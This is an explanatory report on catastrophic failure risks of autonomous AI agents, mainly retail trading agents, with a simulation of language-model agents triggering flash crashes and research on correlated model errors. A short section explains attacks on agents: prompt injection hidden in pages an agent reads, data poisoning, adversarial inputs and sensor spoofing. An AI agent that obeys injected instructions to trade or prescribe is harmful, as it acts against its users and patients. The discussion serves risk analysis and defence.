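# How autonomous AI agents could fail catastrophically in finance, healthcare and driving

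## What the agents do in each sector and what counts as a catastrophic failure

An autonomous agent observes its surroundings, decides what to do, and acts without a person approving each action. Trading agents buy and sell shares for private investors. Robotaxis carry passengers without a human driver. In medicine, agents that could order tests or adjust treatment are at an earlier stage and are far outnumbered by software that only gives advice. In all three fields, a wrong action can cause irreversible harm before anyone has reviewed the decision.

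The word "agent" has no agreed definition. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), a public database of 67 systems available at the end of 2024, does not propose one and selects systems by four properties: they can reach a goal without precise instructions on how, affect the world with little or no human mediation, behave as if pursuing an objective, and make plans and carry them out step by step. The lack of human mediation matters most for harm because an agent can do damage directly, whereas chatbots, as Casper and colleagues observe, often do it through a person who acts on what they wrote.

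This also means that the same product can be an autonomous agent for one user but not for another. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes an optional setting at the American brokerage Robinhood that makes the agent ask for final approval before each transaction. The software is an autonomous agent only for customers who have this setting off, because with it on, the agent just recommends trades and prepares the orders.

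### How the loop runs

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, describe an agent built on a language model as a feedback loop in which the agent reasons, acts, observes the outcome and reasons again. The agent also has a planning component, a memory that carries information from one round to the next, and tools, which are outside software the model can call to search the web, query a database or place an order. Each action changes the environment that other people and agents then observe.

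A Robinhood customer can tell a trading agent in plain English to check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold. The agent fetches prices, news and the contents of the account. Its model compares these with the customer's instruction and anything it has stored from earlier days, and sends an order if the conditions are met. The completed order may move the price a little. Price impact is how far the price moves for each share of net buying or selling. One small order in a large company's shares has almost no effect, but the new price is an input for every other agent that watches the share.

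A clinical agent might manage a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The agent reads the latest blood test, the list of other medicines and the doctor's notes. It compares them with a guideline and the patient's earlier responses, writes a new prescription and books the next test. The patient takes the new dose, clotting changes, and the next test measures the result. The agent also writes a note in the record, which the next person or machine to read it will treat as part of the patient's history. If the first blood test belonged to somebody else, both the new dose and the note are based on another patient's result.

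A robotaxi repeats the same steps many times a second. It combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into one picture of the road, a step called sensor fusion. The driving software then estimates where other vehicles and pedestrians will go, chooses a path, and steers or brakes. Drivers behind the car react, and their movements become part of its next input. The car is an agent because it turns and stops without anyone approving each action, and it doesn't need a language model to do so.

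These loops run at very different speeds, which determines who could step in. A pharmacist has hours to query an odd prescription, but an order for a heavily traded share can fill in well under a second, and a passenger has no time to review a decision to brake.

Software did parts of this work long before language models, and trading algorithms were already common at the time of the 2010 flash crash in American shares. A conventional algorithm follows rules or a numerical model that its programmers fixed beforehand, and it mostly takes in prices, volumes and other figures. Wang and Saxena say that agents built on language models differ because they are more adaptable and can handle ordinary language. Such an agent can read a press release or a social-media post and decide what it means for a share. This makes it more useful, but any page it opens could also lead it into error. The older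 algorithms had problems too, including several firms running similar strategies, so on that point agents differ only in degree. People who have never met, and who write quite different instructions, may now rely on the same underlying model.

Single-purpose diagnostic software is narrower still. IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2018, examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or a repeat screening in a year. It can misread a photograph, but it cannot prescribe a drug or cancel an appointment. Because it doesn't read the patient's notes, a misleading sentence in them cannot affect its recommendation.

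### Catastrophic failures, with and without an attacker

From here on, "catastrophic" describes a failure whose harm either is severe and cannot be undone or reaches many people at once. A fatal overdose meets the first condition even with a single victim. A flash crash, in which prices fall steeply and largely recover within minutes or an hour, meets the second. An investor who sold near the bottom may well have lost the difference for good.

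Many bad outcomes are not catastrophic. Robinhood (2026) warns customers that agentic trading can cost them their entire investment, that an agent may misinterpret instructions or act on outdated information, and that its trading may be hard to stop in real time. The company also confines each agent to a dedicated account holding only the money the customer has deposited there. An agent that empties one such account has failed badly, but the loss is limited to that money and falls on one person. The same error could be catastrophic if it occurred in many thousands of accounts on the same afternoon.

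Wang and Saxena rate trading agents separately on robustness, which concerns failures that need no attacker, and security, which concerns failures that do. Under robustness they ask whether an agent can foresee market turbulence, react to a shock, contain its losses and recover. Under security they consider three routes of attack: manipulating the sources an agent reads, compromising the agent itself, and using a compromised agent against the rest of the market. They add that the two cannot be assessed in isolation, since an attacker can deliberately cause the shock that a fragile agent mishandles. This seems right, and it limits what accident rates can show. An accident rate describes how often a dangerous situation arises by chance, but an attacker picks the situation and the moment. It is therefore little reassurance that ordinary operation exposes a weakness only once in ten years if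 somebody can find it and trigger it on purpose.

Several kinds of attack recur across the three sectors. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a model misreads it. The standard formula states the attacker's problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, such as a scan or a camera image, and y is the correct answer. The model f is given the altered input x + δ, and L measures how wrong its answer is. The bound ε keeps the change δ small. For images, often no pixel may change by more than ε, so that a person would not notice the difference. The attacker searches for the permitted δ that makes L largest.

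That search distinguishes an adversarial example from noise. A model can tolerate heavy random noise and still fail on a much fainter adversarial pattern, because random noise almost never points in the harmful direction. Testing with noisy images is therefore a poor measure of resistance to attack. The formula fits images and sensor readings best. News stories have no obvious equivalent of "no pixel changes by more than ε", and a false headline need not resemble a true one. On the road, an attacker may not touch the digital image and may instead use sensor spoofing, which means feeding a sensor a false signal so that it reports something nonexistent or misses something real.

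In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. This can happen because a language model receives the user's request and the web page the agent has opened as one sequence of words, and has to infer which parts are commands. Training makes models better at this, but not fully reliable. Wang and Saxena cite tests in which injected instructions still succeeded against models of the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 3 generations. The damage depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only write summaries may produce a bad summary, but one that can place orders or write prescriptions may do either on the attacker's instructions.

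Data poisoning happens earlier, when somebody plants false material in the data a model learns from or in a reference collection it uses. The cause is hard to trace afterwards because there may be no suspicious input when the agent makes its decision. Poisoned material can also affect every agent that depends on the same model or collection, which makes the attack look more like an ordinary shared defect.

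### One fault in a thousand agents

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many systems fail together because they share a model, an input or a software version.

Suppose 1,000 agents are working on a given day and each has a 1% chance of developing a fault. If the faults are independent, an average of 10 agents will fail per day, with a standard deviation of about 3. More than 20 will fail on fewer than one day in 500. The chance that all 1,000 fail together is 0.01 to the power of 1,000, which is effectively zero.

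Now suppose all 1,000 agents depend on one component that has a 1% chance of a fault each day. Each agent still has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, and the average is still 10 failures a day, but all 1,000 now fail together on about one day in 100 and none fail on the other days.

Real systems fall somewhere in between, and the intermediate cases are worse than intuition suggests. Let n be the number of agents, p the chance that any one fails, and ρ the correlation between the failures of any two. The variance of the number of failures is then

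n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) ρ]

The standard deviation is 3 when ρ = 0, the independent case, and about 100 when ρ = 1. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to about 32, because the term in brackets grows with the number of agents. For the same reason, the effect of a shared weakness does not average out as more agents are added.

A developer who tests one agent at a time will measure its failure probability p accurately but learn nothing about ρ, the correlation between failures of different agents. Two products with identical test results can therefore carry quite different risks once thousands of copies are running. If ten robotaxis in a city stop, the operator can tow them away, but a thousand stopping at once could also block ambulances.

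### How far deployment had gone by late 2026

Until recently, most agents did ordinary company work. Casper and colleagues catalogued 67 systems at the end of 2024, and 50 of them specialised in software engineering or in operating a computer. The catalogue had no separate category for medicine or finance. Only 13 of the 67 systems had a published safety policy, and only 6 had published results from outside testing.

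Robotaxis had developed separately by then, and a thousand agents, as in the example, is a realistic number for them. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, had a few thousand cars by the end of 2025.

Clinical agents are harder to count because, as with Robinhood's approval setting, the same system can be an adviser or an autonomous agent depending on whether a person must approve its output. Software that drafts prescriptions, for example, is an adviser only if a doctor must sign them. Usually, software still drafts, flags or ranks, and a clinician decides. How much protection the clinician provides depends on automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough.

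The best figures come from retail trading, where the use of agents is small but growing fast. In May 2026 Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a dedicated account, at first only to trade shares. Robinhood (2026) reported nearly 100,000 such accounts in its second-quarter results, which also listed options and crypto among the assets agents could trade. The accounts held over $100 million, or roughly $1,000 each, according to the copy of the release at Mondo Visione (2026). By late September the company was reporting more than 150,000 customers with agentic accounts, according to Roberts. That is about half of one percent of its roughly 29 million customers.

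In the same week, Robinhood offered all 29 million customers an agent inside its own app that they could set up without technical skill. In the demonstration Roberts saw, the customer chose among three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Other firms, including eToro, Public and Coinbase, let customers connect their own agents but had not yet offered a non-technical version at that scale.

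Roberts says agents are "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day, a widely repeated figure, but TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026) describes the same 30 million as tool queries. Across 150,000 accounts, that is about 200 a day each. The accounts held about $1,000 on average in the summer, so 200 daily requests for prices and news are more plausible than 200 trades, which would not be believable.

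Banks and investment firms have moved more slowly. In the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, published in April 2026, the Bank of England committee that watches for threats to the whole financial system found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI for core decisions such as lending, insurance underwriting or trading. One main reason was that firms thought such systems were too hard to interpret and predict for the gains to justify the risk. The Committee concluded that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risk was likely to increase, potentially rapidly. It was also concerned about incentives, because a firm that deploys an agent keeps the profit while everyone bears the harm from a market more prone to sharp movements. It asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates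 the conduct of British financial firms, to do further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, a commentary by a hydrologist, argues that the Committee is watching the wrong people. He had never traded before he used an AI coding tool to build a system that trades on prediction markets around the clock without supervision. He argues that regulators survey regulated firms and cannot see the thousands of individuals running home-made agents on the same few models. His figures for how common such agents are come second-hand. His point about scope is better supported, because the monitoring that the Bank of England describes covers regulated firms, and the Committee met two months before Robinhood opened its platform to agents. But $100 million is tiny beside the American stock market, and nothing known so far about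 retail agents contradicts the Committee's judgement that there was no systemic risk yet. The damage that a modest number of agents could do depends on how many sell at the same moment and how many buyers there are.

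## How selling by many trading agents becomes a flash crash

A share price can crash without any bad news about what the shares are worth if some traders sell faster than others are ready to buy and the falling price prompts more traders to sell. Markets had this weakness long before language models, and the best-documented case, from 2010, began with a very simple algorithm. For agents built on language models, the evidence so far comes from a simulation.

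### From one large sale to a crash

Buyers and sellers on an exchange post orders that wait in a list, called the order book, until someone trades with them. Suppose buyers have posted orders for 1,000 shares at every cent below $100. An investor who sells 5,000 shares at once fills the orders at the five highest prices, and the price drops to $99.95. Normally the dip lasts only a moment, because other traders see a $100 share selling for slightly less and buy it.

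The problem begins when another 5,000 shares are put up for sale before those traders arrive. Many of the waiting buy orders belong to intermediaries, firms that buy from sellers in a hurry and hope to resell soon afterwards at a slightly higher price. Each purchase uses up some of the risk they are willing to carry, so after enough purchases they lower their bids, post smaller orders or leave. Traders call this thinning liquidity, and it raises the price impact of later sales. If buyers now offer to take only 100 shares at each cent, the same sale of 5,000 shares pushes the price down to $99.50, ten times as far as before.

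The falling price then triggers more selling. Some investors have placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a set level. Some trading programs also follow rules or models that lead them to sell when the price falls. These sales meet an even thinner order book, so they push the price down further and trigger more sales. The spiral ends when these sellers have nothing left to sell or a trading halt interrupts them. Longer-term investors then buy the shares because they look cheap, and the price recovers most of its loss.

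### The crash of May 6, 2010

American share prices had been weak all day because of worrying economic news from Europe. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, the federal agencies that regulate futures and shares, reports that the main indices were already down more than 4% when they dropped another 5 to 6% within minutes and then rebounded.

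The agencies' staff traced the sudden part of the fall to one order. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a large fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index, and the fund was selling them to protect itself against a fall in shares it meant to keep. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The algorithm finished in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the fund had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, using people as well as algorithms that took account of price and time.

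*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), the main academic study, measured how much the intermediaries could absorb. It used the exchange's record of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before, with account identifiers, to sort more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. It classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders and roughly 190 slower ones as market makers. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts net during the four days. In the minutes before the crash, investors reducing their holdings sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Most of the excess went to traders who probably bought the futures while selling the underlying shares, and so spread the fall to the stock market.

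Kirilenko and colleagues use an economic theory to explain why intermediaries had so little capacity to absorb the selling. Being ready to buy at every moment costs money, so intermediaries keep enough capacity for ordinary imbalances but too little for a rare large one. When that happens, traders will buy only at a steep discount.

The high-frequency traders soon had as many contracts as they wanted and began selling to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an account in the futures trade press, gives the official figures for 14 seconds shortly after 2:45 p.m. These firms traded over 27,000 contracts in that time, about 49% of all volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The same few firms were passing contracts back and forth, so the heavy trading did not mean, as it usually does, that there were plenty of buyers. Every trade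 still counted as volume under the fund's instruction, and more volume allowed its algorithm to sell more in the following minute.

By 2:45:28 the waiting buy orders in the E-mini had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level. The exchange's systems then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its price before the drop. But between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 individual shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. Many of the orders behind these trades came from retail customers, and many of the sell orders were stop-losses.

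CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, was an early critic of the official account. It said the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the fund was selling. Even if both figures are right, they don't rule out the order as a cause of the crash, because volume is a poor measure of how much selling a market can absorb. The 27,000 contracts that high-frequency traders passed among themselves in 14 seconds added a lot to volume but absorbed almost none of the selling. The fund's order was more than twelve times the size of the intermediaries' 6,000 contracts.

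The case against a single cause is stronger. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) found "no one culprit" and pointed out that liquidity was drying up before the fund began selling. The fund's order probably would not have had the same effect in a more liquid market. Researchers also disagree about how aggressively the fund sold. The market-data firm Nanex argued that the fund's algorithm only posted offers and waited for buyers, while a later academic study found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which trade at once at whatever price is available.

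An earlier version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it more violent. The published version claims only that, when prices collapsed, the relation between trading and price changed for the slower market makers but stayed the same for the high-frequency traders. This is more worrying than a malfunction would have been, because the market fell by more than 5% in minutes while the high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern and the fund's algorithm followed its instructions.

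### A simulated market of language-model agents

Wang and Saxena tested what happens when the hurried sellers are agents built on language models. They first measured how three models trade a single holding: OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash and Google's gemini-3.5-flash. Each model received each of 108 market snapshots three times. The snapshots listed recent prices and the profit or loss on a holding of 300 shares, and half also included an unsourced headline about an investigation into the company's accounts. With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time, and the orders covered all or nearly all of the 300 shares.

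The models responded differently to price movements alone. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases where the price had fallen 6% in five minutes and its holding was already at a loss. Gemini sold in up to a third of such cases, but it also bought after price falls when its holding was new.

These frequencies then determined how agents behaved in a simulated market, which trades one stock for one hour in one-second steps. The stock is always worth $100, so any lower price is a measurable error. Each agent manages 300 shares and makes a decision every 240 seconds, at staggered times. The interval comes from TradingAgents, a widely copied academic design in which several model-driven roles discuss each trade. Wang and Saxena timed it at over 240 seconds per decision.

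The price follows a simple rule:

price change in one second = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + small random noise

Here λ is the price impact, which starts at $0.0004 per share. To represent thinning liquidity, the simulation raises λ up to fivefold if the price has been volatile over the past minute. Value traders, who know what the share is worth, take the other side. They buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100.

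One of three shocks occurs at minute ten. The first is a fake headline, which reaches each agent with probability 14/15 and by itself lowers the price by only 0.1%. The second is a sell program, with no attacker involved, that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes. The third is a larger program that sells 220,000 shares over five minutes to produce a crash about the size of the one in 2010. Wang and Saxena call any fall of 5% or more a flash crash, and any fall of 10% or more a severe one.

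A hand calculation gives a rough estimate of the price drop. If selling continues at a steady rate, the price falls until the value traders buy as many shares a second as the others sell. The price gap in dollars is then the selling rate divided by 80. The fourth column of the table shows this estimate, and the last column shows the simulated result. At a price of $100, a one-dollar gap is one percent.

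| Shock | Shares sold | Shares per second | Gap by arithmetic | Simulated fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell program, no agents | 120,000 in 600 s | 200 | $2.50 | 2.6% |
| 2010-sized crash, no agents | 220,000 in 300 s | 733 | $9.17 | 9.2% |
| Fake headline, 400 agents | about 112,000 in 240 s | 467 | $5.83 | 9.6% |

The first two rows match almost exactly. Price impact drops out of the balance because, with steady selling, it only determines how fast the price reaches its low point. The headline causes a much deeper fall than the arithmetic gives because the agents don't sell steadily. Each agent sells everything in one order. An order of 300 shares moves the price by $0.12 in a calm market and by $0.60 when liquidity is thinnest. At that point, five such orders in the same second move the price by $3 before the value traders can respond. This sudden move raises measured volatility, which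 raises the price impact of the next order.

By the same arithmetic, a 5% fall would take about 343 agents, but far fewer were enough in the simulation. With DeepSeek's behaviour, the headline crashed the market in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed for all three models. When Wang and Saxena switched off the thinning of liquidity, 200 agents never caused a crash and 400 always did, as the hand calculation predicts. Thinning therefore explains most of the gap between the calculated threshold and the lower one in the simulation.

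The sell program unloads 120,000 shares, and the price falls by only 2.6%. Two hundred agents hold just 60,000 shares between them, but they make the price fall further because their orders arrive in lumps and within four minutes instead of ten.

In one run with 400 agents, the price stayed at $100 until the first orders arrived four minutes after the headline, then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes. The recovery was fast because, under the price rule, value traders close about 3% of the remaining gap each second once selling stops and price impact is at its calm level, which halves the gap in about 21 seconds. The agents' owners missed the rebound. They ended up 5.2% worse off with 400 agents than if they had held their shares, and 10.5% worse off with 800.

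Even correct news can lead to a harmful rush to sell. When the share's true value fell by 8%, 400 agents pushed the price another 9.6 to 11.1% below the new value, depending on the model. Their owners finished 4.2 to 5.9 points behind investors who kept their shares.

### When agents deepen a fall they did not start

A falling price, like a headline, can give every agent a reason to sell at the same time. The sell program alone is harmless in this market. With DeepSeek agents added, it led to a flash crash in 32% of runs with 200 agents and 94% with 300, because the first dip put their holdings at a loss and they began to sell as well. It took more Gemini agents to produce crashes, because some of them were buying. Crashes occurred in 58% of runs with 600 Gemini agents and 92% with 800. Luna agents had no effect.

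In the 2010-sized crash, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%. The agents sold about two-thirds of their owners' shares at prices at least 5% too low. When the same 400 agents made decisions every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the fall reached 35.9%. Faster models made the crash worse here because they let the agents sell while the original selling was still under way.

The balance between sellers and value traders also explains most of this. If every agent sells its 300 shares within one decision interval while the outside program is still running, adding the two selling rates and dividing by 80 gives the middle column below. These figures are again arithmetic, not a result of the paper.

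| DeepSeek agents and decision interval | Fall by arithmetic | Simulated fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 200, every 240 s | 12.3% | 13.8% |
| 400, every 240 s | 15.4% | 17.3% |
| 800, every 240 s | 21.7% | 23.7% |
| 400, every 120 s | 21.7% | 24.6% |
| 400, every 60 s | 34.2% | 35.9% |

The fit is better than we should expect from the assumption, since not every agent sells and not all sales overlap with the program. But the assumption helps explain the mechanism. Doubling the number of agents has nearly the same effect as doubling their speed, because both double the number of shares that reach the market each second.

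### How much the result depends on the set-up

Wang and Saxena changed one assumption at a time, and the timing of decisions mattered most. Real agents do not all make decisions at the same interval. When each agent's interval was drawn at random between 60 and 600 seconds, the headline crashed the market in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, down from 100%, but still in 97% of runs with 600 agents. Splitting each agent's sale into four smaller orders helped in the same way. It cut the crash rate with 200 agents to zero, but 400 agents still crashed the market every time. Variation in timing therefore raises the number of agents needed for a crash but does not remove the danger.

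Some of the effects also depend on a thin market. Selling 120,000 shares, about $12 million, over ten minutes moves the price in this market by 2.6%, which is typical of a thinly traded stock. With twice as much buying by value traders, 400 DeepSeek agents no longer turned the sell program into a crash, and the price fell by 2.2%. The headline crash depended less on a thin market, because all 400 agents still sold at once. In markets five or ten times deeper, it took about five or ten times as many agents to cause it.

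To test whether a table of measured frequencies can stand in for a model making decisions, Wang and Saxena let Luna decide live for every agent in the ten minutes after the headline. The some 10,000 separate calls included the prices its own agents had already moved. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in 5 of 5 with 400, the same as with the table. The agents' behaviour after price falls is less certain because it is estimated from nine answers for each market state. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the sell program into a crash ranged from 0 to 100%, so the Gemini figures for that shock are unreliable. In the same resampling, 400 DeepSeek agents consistently deepened the 2010-sized crash, by 15.8% to 18.1%.

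Other simplifications are harder to test within the simulation. Its value traders always know that the share is worth $100, and they never run out of money or become too afraid to buy. Real buyers who had just read about an accounting investigation would not know whether to believe the news, and might wait. In this respect, real crashes could be worse, or at least slower to recover. However, the simulated shock is harsher than the 2010 crash it is modelled on. Wang and Saxena compress a 9.2% fall into a few minutes, whereas in 2010 prices had already fallen more than 4% before the sudden drop began.

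The largest difference between the simulation and today's market is how much money each agent holds. Each simulated agent holds 300 shares at $100, or $30,000, while the average Robinhood agentic account held roughly $1,000 in the summer of 2026. Wang and Saxena note that 1,500 agents, enough to crash a market five times deeper than theirs, would be about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts. But those 1,500 agents would own $45 million, a large part of all the money in Robinhood's agentic accounts at the time. Even in the original thin market, where 300 agents cause a crash in every run, matching their holdings would take 9,000 average accounts, all fully invested in the same obscure stock. That many small orders would also arrive more evenly than 300 large ones and do less damage.

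The paper is a preprint, and its agents are deliberately simple. They trade one stock, and the simulation omits the parts of real products that might slow or stop a sale. The simulated crash rates show that selling whole positions within one short interval can crash a market that would absorb the same shares over a longer time, but they do not give the probability of a crash on a real exchange.

### Claims that agents have already crashed a market

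There is so far no confirmed case of a regulator or exchange attributing a real crash to agents built on language models, although several websites publish claims to the contrary.

*AI Agents Cause First Major Financial Trading Incident*, a post on the blog of the vendor CallSphere, describes an "Agent Flash Crash" on March 11, 2026, and claims that the SEC blamed it on trading agents. No known SEC finding supports this, and the post's figures contradict each other. The S&P 500 supposedly fell 2.3% in 47 seconds, which would erase more than a trillion dollars of market value, yet the post describes a loss of about $500 million among a group of mid-sized technology companies.

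BlockEden.xyz's *The February Wick* (2026), also from a vendor, reports that some 15,000 agents running versions of one open-source trading model crashed a crypto market in three seconds and destroyed $400 million. This report, too, lacks official confirmation. The speed of the crash is another reason to doubt that language models caused it, since a design like TradingAgents needs four minutes for one decision. Conventional trading bots seem more likely.

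A third claim, made by AMBCrypto, is that AI bots misread market signals and caused the crypto crash of October 2025. Exchanges liquidated about $19 billion of positions in that crash, meaning that they closed out traders who had borrowed to invest and could no longer cover their losses. But exchanges apply the same liquidation rules whether a person or a bot opened the position, and liquidations can cascade without any AI, so the amount liquidated is not evidence of who or what started the crash.

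Share prices can also fall because investors worry about AI, which is different from a crash caused by trading agents. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) describes a dip in February 2026 that came partly from a research firm's fictional scenario in which AI agents replace office workers and consumer spending collapses. Nothing suggests that trading agents caused that dip.

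Officials have so far spoken of what agents could do. In a June 2026 speech, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they respond to the same triggers in similar ways (The Business Times, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*). She added that investors still used AI largely for lower-risk tasks such as research. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, gave a similar warning and was also concerned that agents might collude or stop providing liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank is now working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank to find out whether agents herd.

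## Whether trading agents act alike

The Bank of England's warnings and the simulated crash both rest on the assumption that agents will respond to the same triggers in similar ways. When language models answer quiz or forecasting questions, they make the same mistakes as each other far more often than people do. In a Federal Reserve experiment, however, they followed other traders less than finance professionals did. These findings can both be true, because traders can sell at the same time without copying each other.

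### Same model, same inputs, same instructions

Agents that run on the same model share its knowledge and gaps, so they tend to misread the same sentence in the same way. Of the 15 academic trading designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed, 12 run on OpenAI's GPT-4 family. Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Wang and Saxena cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were more alike, even when different companies had built the models.

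Agents that run on different models can still read the same material. All 15 designs use past prices, 14 use news and 12 use company filings. Home-made agents often depend on a handful of free data feeds. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four forecasting agents on different models picked the same winner in 92% of matches, because each agent's probabilities closely followed the betting market's (correlations of 0.97 to 0.99). They disagreed on only eight matches, all of them close to even. Such agreement is harmless unless the shared source is wrong, in which case the agents make the same mistake together. According to Wang and Saxena, Ross and colleagues found that simulated traders who read the same misleading commentary mispriced shares together, and that more capable models acted more alike.

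Agents can also act alike because they have the same instructions. If thousands of customers tell their agents to sell once a holding has lost 5%, the agents will sell at similar prices whichever model they use. Wang and Saxena also cite a stress test by Apte in which giving trading agents the same prompt concentrated their actions. Customers usually write their own instructions, but they may copy a popular template, and a broker can add standing instructions to every agent it runs.

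The right remedy depends on why the agents act alike. If they all read the same false headline, adding a second model does not help. A second news source is equally ineffective when every customer has copied the same stop-loss rule.

### How many independent opinions a crowd holds

Suppose n forecasters make errors of the same typical size, with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is then

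σ² [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The term in brackets also appeared in the formula for the number of failures among a thousand agents. A group of m independent forecasters would have an average error with variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the crowd is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent agents, m, equals n when the correlation ρ is 0 and falls to 1 when ρ is 1. For values of ρ in between, each added agent raises m by less than the one before, and m never exceeds 1/ρ.

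*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The copies bet on questions about common misconceptions, each with one true and one false answer, in a simulated market whose price reflected their combined confidence. On many questions, nearly all ten were right or nearly all ten were wrong. The market chose correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone. That gap is within the margin of error, but the market showed no benefit from combining ten copies, and markets of up to 40 copies did no better.

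Wang and Saxena summarise this result as ten forecasters being worth about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, then 1.4 = 10 / (1 + 9ρ), which gives ρ of about 0.68. The original paper has two figures close to this correlation. The Llama copies in the market had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten of them worth 1.38. When small models from four families answered alone, copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.679, which makes ten worth 1.41 by the formula, although the paper gives 1.42. Pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.40, and ten forecasters with that correlation would be worth 2.2.

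Much of the similarity comes from preference optimisation, a late stage of training in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the one that people or another model preferred. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after this stage. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one about nine times larger. They attribute the rise to the training narrowing the range of answers a model gives, so that separate copies give the same answer more often.

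Larger commercial models have also made strongly correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while the correlation among people is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Without the questions whose answers the models might have seen in training, the average was 0.78. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to these correlations and to those from Begin and colleagues.

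| Forecasters | Error correlation ρ | Ten are worth | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.1 to 0.3 | 5.3 to 2.7 | 10 to 3.3 |
| Small models from different families | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Copies of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The rows come from different sets of questions, so small differences between them mean little. Human crowds are also far from independent. The assumption that all pairs are equally correlated seems tolerable, at least in the one case where someone checked it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculated that nine AI judges were worth 2.18 independent ones, or 2.16 by a second method that uses the whole pattern of correlations. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), the strongest standard models made tightly correlated forecasts, but Grok 4 and a specially trained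 model were less correlated with them.

These results are far from showing that trading agents would cause a crash. A quiz about misconceptions probably exaggerates ρ, because models learn the same misconceptions from the same web pages. The quiz also doesn't test what an agent would sell or when. The formula measures how much accuracy a crowd gains by averaging, whereas a crash depends on how many shares reach the market at once. Even so, in a market of near-identical forecasters, few will notice a mistake and buy when the rest are selling.

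### Whether agents copy other traders

To detect herding, an experimenter has to separate what a trader knows from what the trader sees others do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) did this by repeating a 2009 experiment, replacing its 32 finance professionals in London with language models.

A computer sets the value of an asset at either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing, and each has a private signal that is correct 70% of the time. They also see the earlier trades and the current price, which a simulated dealer adjusts after each trade. Traders state in advance what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one. Anyone who would buy in both cases, or sell in both, is ignoring the signal. Such a trade counts as herding if it follows the majority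 of earlier trades and as contrarian trading if it goes against the majority.

In one version of the game, the price already reflects everything that earlier trades reveal, so a trader never gains by ignoring their own signal. The price starts at 50 and rises to 70 after a first purchase. A second trader with a bad signal can infer that the first had a good one. The two signals cancel out, so the asset is worth 50 on average and the second trader should sell at 70.

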